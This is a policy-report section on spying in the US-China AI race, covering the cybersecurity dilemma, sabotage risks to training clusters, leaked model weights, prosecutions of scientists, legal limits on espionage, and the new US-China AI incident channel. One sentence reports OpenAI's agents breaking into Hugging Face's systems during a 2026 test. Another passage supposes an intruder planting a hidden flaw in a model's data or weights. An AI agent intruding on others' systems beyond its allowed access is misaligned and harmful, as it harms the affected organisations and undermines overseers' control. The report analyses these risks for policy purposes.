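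The most alarming thing a spy can discover is a close race, especially if both sides know how to finish it and expect the winner to dominate the loser. Officials may send a spy in the hope of being reassured by a large lead, but he can't choose what he finds. Spies in 1983, for example, reported very different things.

In the simple model with e = 1 and µ = 1, suppose each team at first knows only its own capability, and then both learn each other's. The race becomes safer if the laggard has less than half the leader's capability and more dangerous if it has more than half. These two cases are equally likely. Small gaps in capability are more common than large ones, with a 36 percent chance of a gap below 0.2 and a 16 percent chance of one above 0.6.

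To tell whether a lead is large, officials also need to know how much time the rival's safety work takes, because the model measures a lead against how much a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose a rival is seven months behind, a middle figure among the published estimates for China. If dropping every precaution would save three months, the rival couldn't catch up that way, and the leader could be completely safe. If it would save a year, the lead would count as 7/12, or about 0.58, and with e = 1 the chance of disaster would be about 42 percent. Even the rival's own researchers may not have worked out how much time their safety work takes.

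## What harm can spying on AI programs do, and what rules limit it?

Spying can make an AI race more dangerous if the rival discovers it, whatever the spy has learned, because the rival may mistake it for preparation for an attack. Someone else may steal the files the spy has copied, and a government that fears spies may turn on innocent researchers. International law does little to restrict spying, and the most specific promises governments have made concern spying to benefit companies.

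### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds by preparing too, and both can end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) argued that hacking makes this problem especially severe.

A government that wants to be able to disable a foreign network in a crisis usually has to break in beforehand, because it can take months to choose the target, develop the tools, get in and set up remote control of the machines.

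A government that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break into foreign networks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the NSA broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using to launch intrusions. The NSA learned about the hackers, their tools and their future targets. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan asked what China would have thought if it had discovered the operation. The Americans wanted the information for defence, but a Chinese investigator would have seen a foreign intruder in an important network.

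The investigator would have trouble telling the difference because spying and sabotage need much the same access, and a saboteur may explore a network for months before doing any damage. The hackers who cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had broken into the electricity companies' networks that spring. A victim that wrongly assumes an intruder is only spying may lose the network when it matters most. The victim therefore has a reason to prepare for sabotage, perhaps by breaking into the intruder's own networks, and the other government then faces the same uncertainty.

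### An intruder in a training cluster

Suppose engineers find that an intruder has copied test scores from the chips training their laboratory's next model. If he could also change files, he might have altered the training data or the saved copies of the model to give it a hidden flaw. The engineers can compare the files with backups and check the records of which ones he opened, but he may have deleted some of those records. Even if the model is undamaged, they still wouldn't know what he had planned to do later.

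A laboratory that finds a spy may have to treat him as a saboteur even if it thinks he probably isn't one. Suppose it puts the chance of sabotage at 5 percent, a ruined training run would cost $500 million, and a pause to check everything would cost $20 million. The expected loss from carrying on is $25 million, which is more than the cost of pausing, so it makes sense to pause. This delays the laboratory's model even if the spy wanted only a table of scores.

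Breaking into an AI training cluster wouldn't reveal much about an intruder's purpose, because both spies and saboteurs would want access to it. By contrast, in February 2024 American agencies concluded that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, was preparing to disrupt power, water and transport systems, partly because spies would have little use for those networks. China denied the accusation. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter rivals through sabotage would add to suspicion of intruders, because it makes espionage the first step towards attacks on data centres.

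### Why most discovered spying hasn't led to escalation

Governments have usually responded to espionage with protests, criminal charges, sanctions or expulsions. In 2015 American officials blamed China for stealing the federal personnel office's records on about 21.5 million people. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would have done the same if it could.

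In December 2020, investigators found that hackers had tampered with a software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company, to give themselves access to thousands of networks. The US government said that Russia's foreign intelligence service had used this access to spy on federal agencies, which Russia denied. The hackers could probably have used the same access to do serious damage. In April 2021, President Biden imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten Russian diplomats.

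Clapper's remark suggests that governments show this restraint partly because they expect others to do what they do themselves. Victims also often discover an intrusion long after it began, when there is no immediate emergency, and can reduce the danger by removing the intruder. Retaliating by hacking may reveal access that they would rather keep.

Voters may not demand retaliation either. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects.

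These are good reasons to expect a single intrusion at an AI laboratory wouldn't start a war. But they come from a period when neither side thought one stolen file or ruined computer run could decide who dominated the world. A government that believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence would have less time to investigate and might think it had much more to lose.

### Losing control of stolen files

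When spies copy a secret, they create another copy that someone else can steal. An intelligence service that took a model's weights would have to protect them at least as well as the laboratory did, and even the NSA has lost control of some of its most valuable secrets.

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

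In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. In June the NotPetya attack used the same tool and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility.

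The leak shows that an agency with expert staff and strict secrecy can lose a dangerous file and that its enemies can then use it, although the NSA had developed these tools itself rather than stealing them. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got them. The tools could have leaked through an insider, an intrusion or a careless operator, and a stolen AI model could leak in any of the same ways.

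If each organisation holding a model's weights had a 5 percent chance of losing them in a given year, copying by three foreign services would raise the chance of at least one loss from 5 percent to about 19 percent. The developer could not fix the problem as Microsoft did, because it can't change or recall other people's copies. It also couldn't refuse dangerous requests or watch for misuse, as it can when customers use the model through its own computers. The danger would fall as defenders prepared for the model's abilities. Copied test scores would be much less dangerous than copied weights.

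### Harm to scientists

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases against 148 people. About 90 percent were of Chinese heritage, and only 40 people had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many cases were still open, partly because some defendants were abroad, so this isn't a final conviction rate. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against the crimes the initiative was meant to stop.

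Prosecutors brought 23 cases over what they called research integrity, in which the alleged offenses included failing to tell a university or funding agency about ties to a Chinese institution. Several of these cases failed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted an engineering professor in Tennessee, and the following January prosecutors dropped their case against a professor at MIT because they no longer thought they could prove it. The initiative also covered real espionage, including the case of the Chinese intelligence officer whom the FBI had brought from Belgium. He received a 20-year sentence in 2022.

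The Justice Department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who had reviewed it, said he had found no sign of racial bias in the decisions to prosecute. He acknowledged that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, and attacks on Asian Americans during the pandemic were another reason for fear.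 Even if the true figures were much lower, the United States would have discouraged many people who were doing nothing wrong.

This would particularly affect American AI laboratories. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. Senior officials have also been quick to suspect people because of their nationality, as in the OpenAI recording case.

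Recruited sources face the worst danger, as the deaths in the CIA's Chinese network showed. But Chinese researchers who merely talk to foreigners may also come under suspicion. In 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, without clearly defining those terms. A researcher who tells a foreign colleague how a Chinese model got around its safeguards can't be sure doing so is legal.

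Conversations like that one can help both countries avoid accidents. Since 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss dangers such as loss of control over AI. If an intelligence service used such a meeting to recruit, each government would have reason to keep its experts at home. Beijing already makes contact harder by restricting AI researchers' travel, though it may be as worried about losing staff as about spies. When contact stops, both governments also lose information that scientists would have shared openly.

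### Is spying illegal under international law?

No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage or gives states a right to spy. Nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its criminal law while sending its own spies abroad. Some lawyers conclude that spying is legal because international law permits whatever it doesn't forbid. Others argue that entering another state's territory or computers without permission violates its sovereignty, and that widespread practice doesn't make such entry lawful.

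The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which 19 legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, concludes that cyber espionage by states does not in itself violate international law, but that the methods used might. For example, most of the experts thought that an agent who physically enters another country to copy data from a computer violates that country's sovereignty. They disagreed about whether remote spying could become unlawful if the harm was severe enough. An operation that damaged a training cluster would be much easier to condemn than one that only read its files.

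The manual doesn't bind any government, and states disagree about the underlying law. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that the law bans forcible or coercive interference but has no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. The African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another's territory is unlawful. Most of the hacking in this report would be illegal by the African Union's standard, but much of it probably would not be by Britain's.

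### Promises not to spy for companies

The United States has long distinguished between spying for national security and spying to help its companies. President Obama put this in writing in January 2014 in Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28). The directive allowed American agencies to collect a foreign company's trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies or industries a commercial advantage. Under a footnote, finding evidence of sanctions violations, or of a foreign government's control over a company, did not count as commercial advantage.

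In October 2022 President Biden replaced most of PPD-28 with Executive Order 14086, which repeats the ban and the exception for national security. President Trump left the order in place in January 2025, when he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders. A data agreement with the European Union depends on it, so the US government has a reason to keep it. The order and PPD-28 cover only signals intelligence, so they don't directly restrict a CIA officer who gets the same secrets from an engineer.

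In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. The agreement didn't cover spying for national security, and it wasn't a treaty.

The early evidence on compliance was encouraging. In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, before the agreement. Around that time, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may reflect better concealment.

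The improvement didn't last, according to American officials. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, though he thought it was still hacking less often than before. A month later prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets for the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation, and the men have not stood trial. The agreement may have changed how China spied and, for a time, how often, but it didn't end commercial hacking.

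### Do current policies fit these promises?

Ellis's statement that Chinese AI companies are legitimate targets doesn't by itself break the American rule, because an agency may spy on a company for national security. His earlier remark about helping American companies keep their technological advantage comes much closer to the purpose that both the order and the 2015 promise forbid. His defenders could argue that AI leadership is a matter of national security, but that exception would allow most of what the ban forbids.

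A better test is who receives the information and why. The CIA would be within the rule if it told the president that a Chinese laboratory had built a model for automated hacking. If it passed the laboratory's training method to an American competitor, it would be doing what the United States has for years accused China of doing. No public evidence shows that the CIA has done this.

According to Global Times, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of ignoring its own 2014 directive. The ministry described the directive's ban on commercial spying correctly, but the article doesn't mention that the directive allows spying on companies for national security or that a later order has replaced most of it.

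China has not published a comparable limit on its own intelligence services, and it hasn't shown that it follows the rule it holds the United States to. Unnamed officials say a team under China's security minister collects intelligence to help Chinese chip companies. If they are right, any theft of trade secrets by the team through hacking would break the 2015 promise. Smuggling chips would not break the promise, although it breaks American export law. Distillation is harder to judge because it would break the promise only if it counts as theft by hacking and the Chinese government carried it out or knowingly supported it. The American accusations about distillation focus on companies.

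### Asking the rival directly

The American and Chinese governments could ask each other about some of these things. They held their first talks devoted to AI in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

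The US and China tried again in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same arrangement but calls the technology AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held a first session during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

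The channel could help when engineers find an intruder and don't know who sent it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese officials might well have blamed the CIA. An early warning from the US government would have given them another explanation to check.

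For rival governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents, Triolo said, each would first have to require its own companies to report them. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

The dialogue could also cover how each country tests models before release, when it would stop a dangerous project, and what it would regard as an attack on its data centres. Neither government is likely to volunteer an unreleased model's test scores or admit to a secret project, and either could lie about an intrusion. But intelligence agencies can check some answers, and a government that expects this has a reason to be careful about what it claims.

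The US-China AI dialogue will suffer if either side treats it mainly as another way to spy. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, said that talks show where China is going with AI, and that without them the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to say very little. Triolo thinks the dialogue's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

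Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

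Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this.
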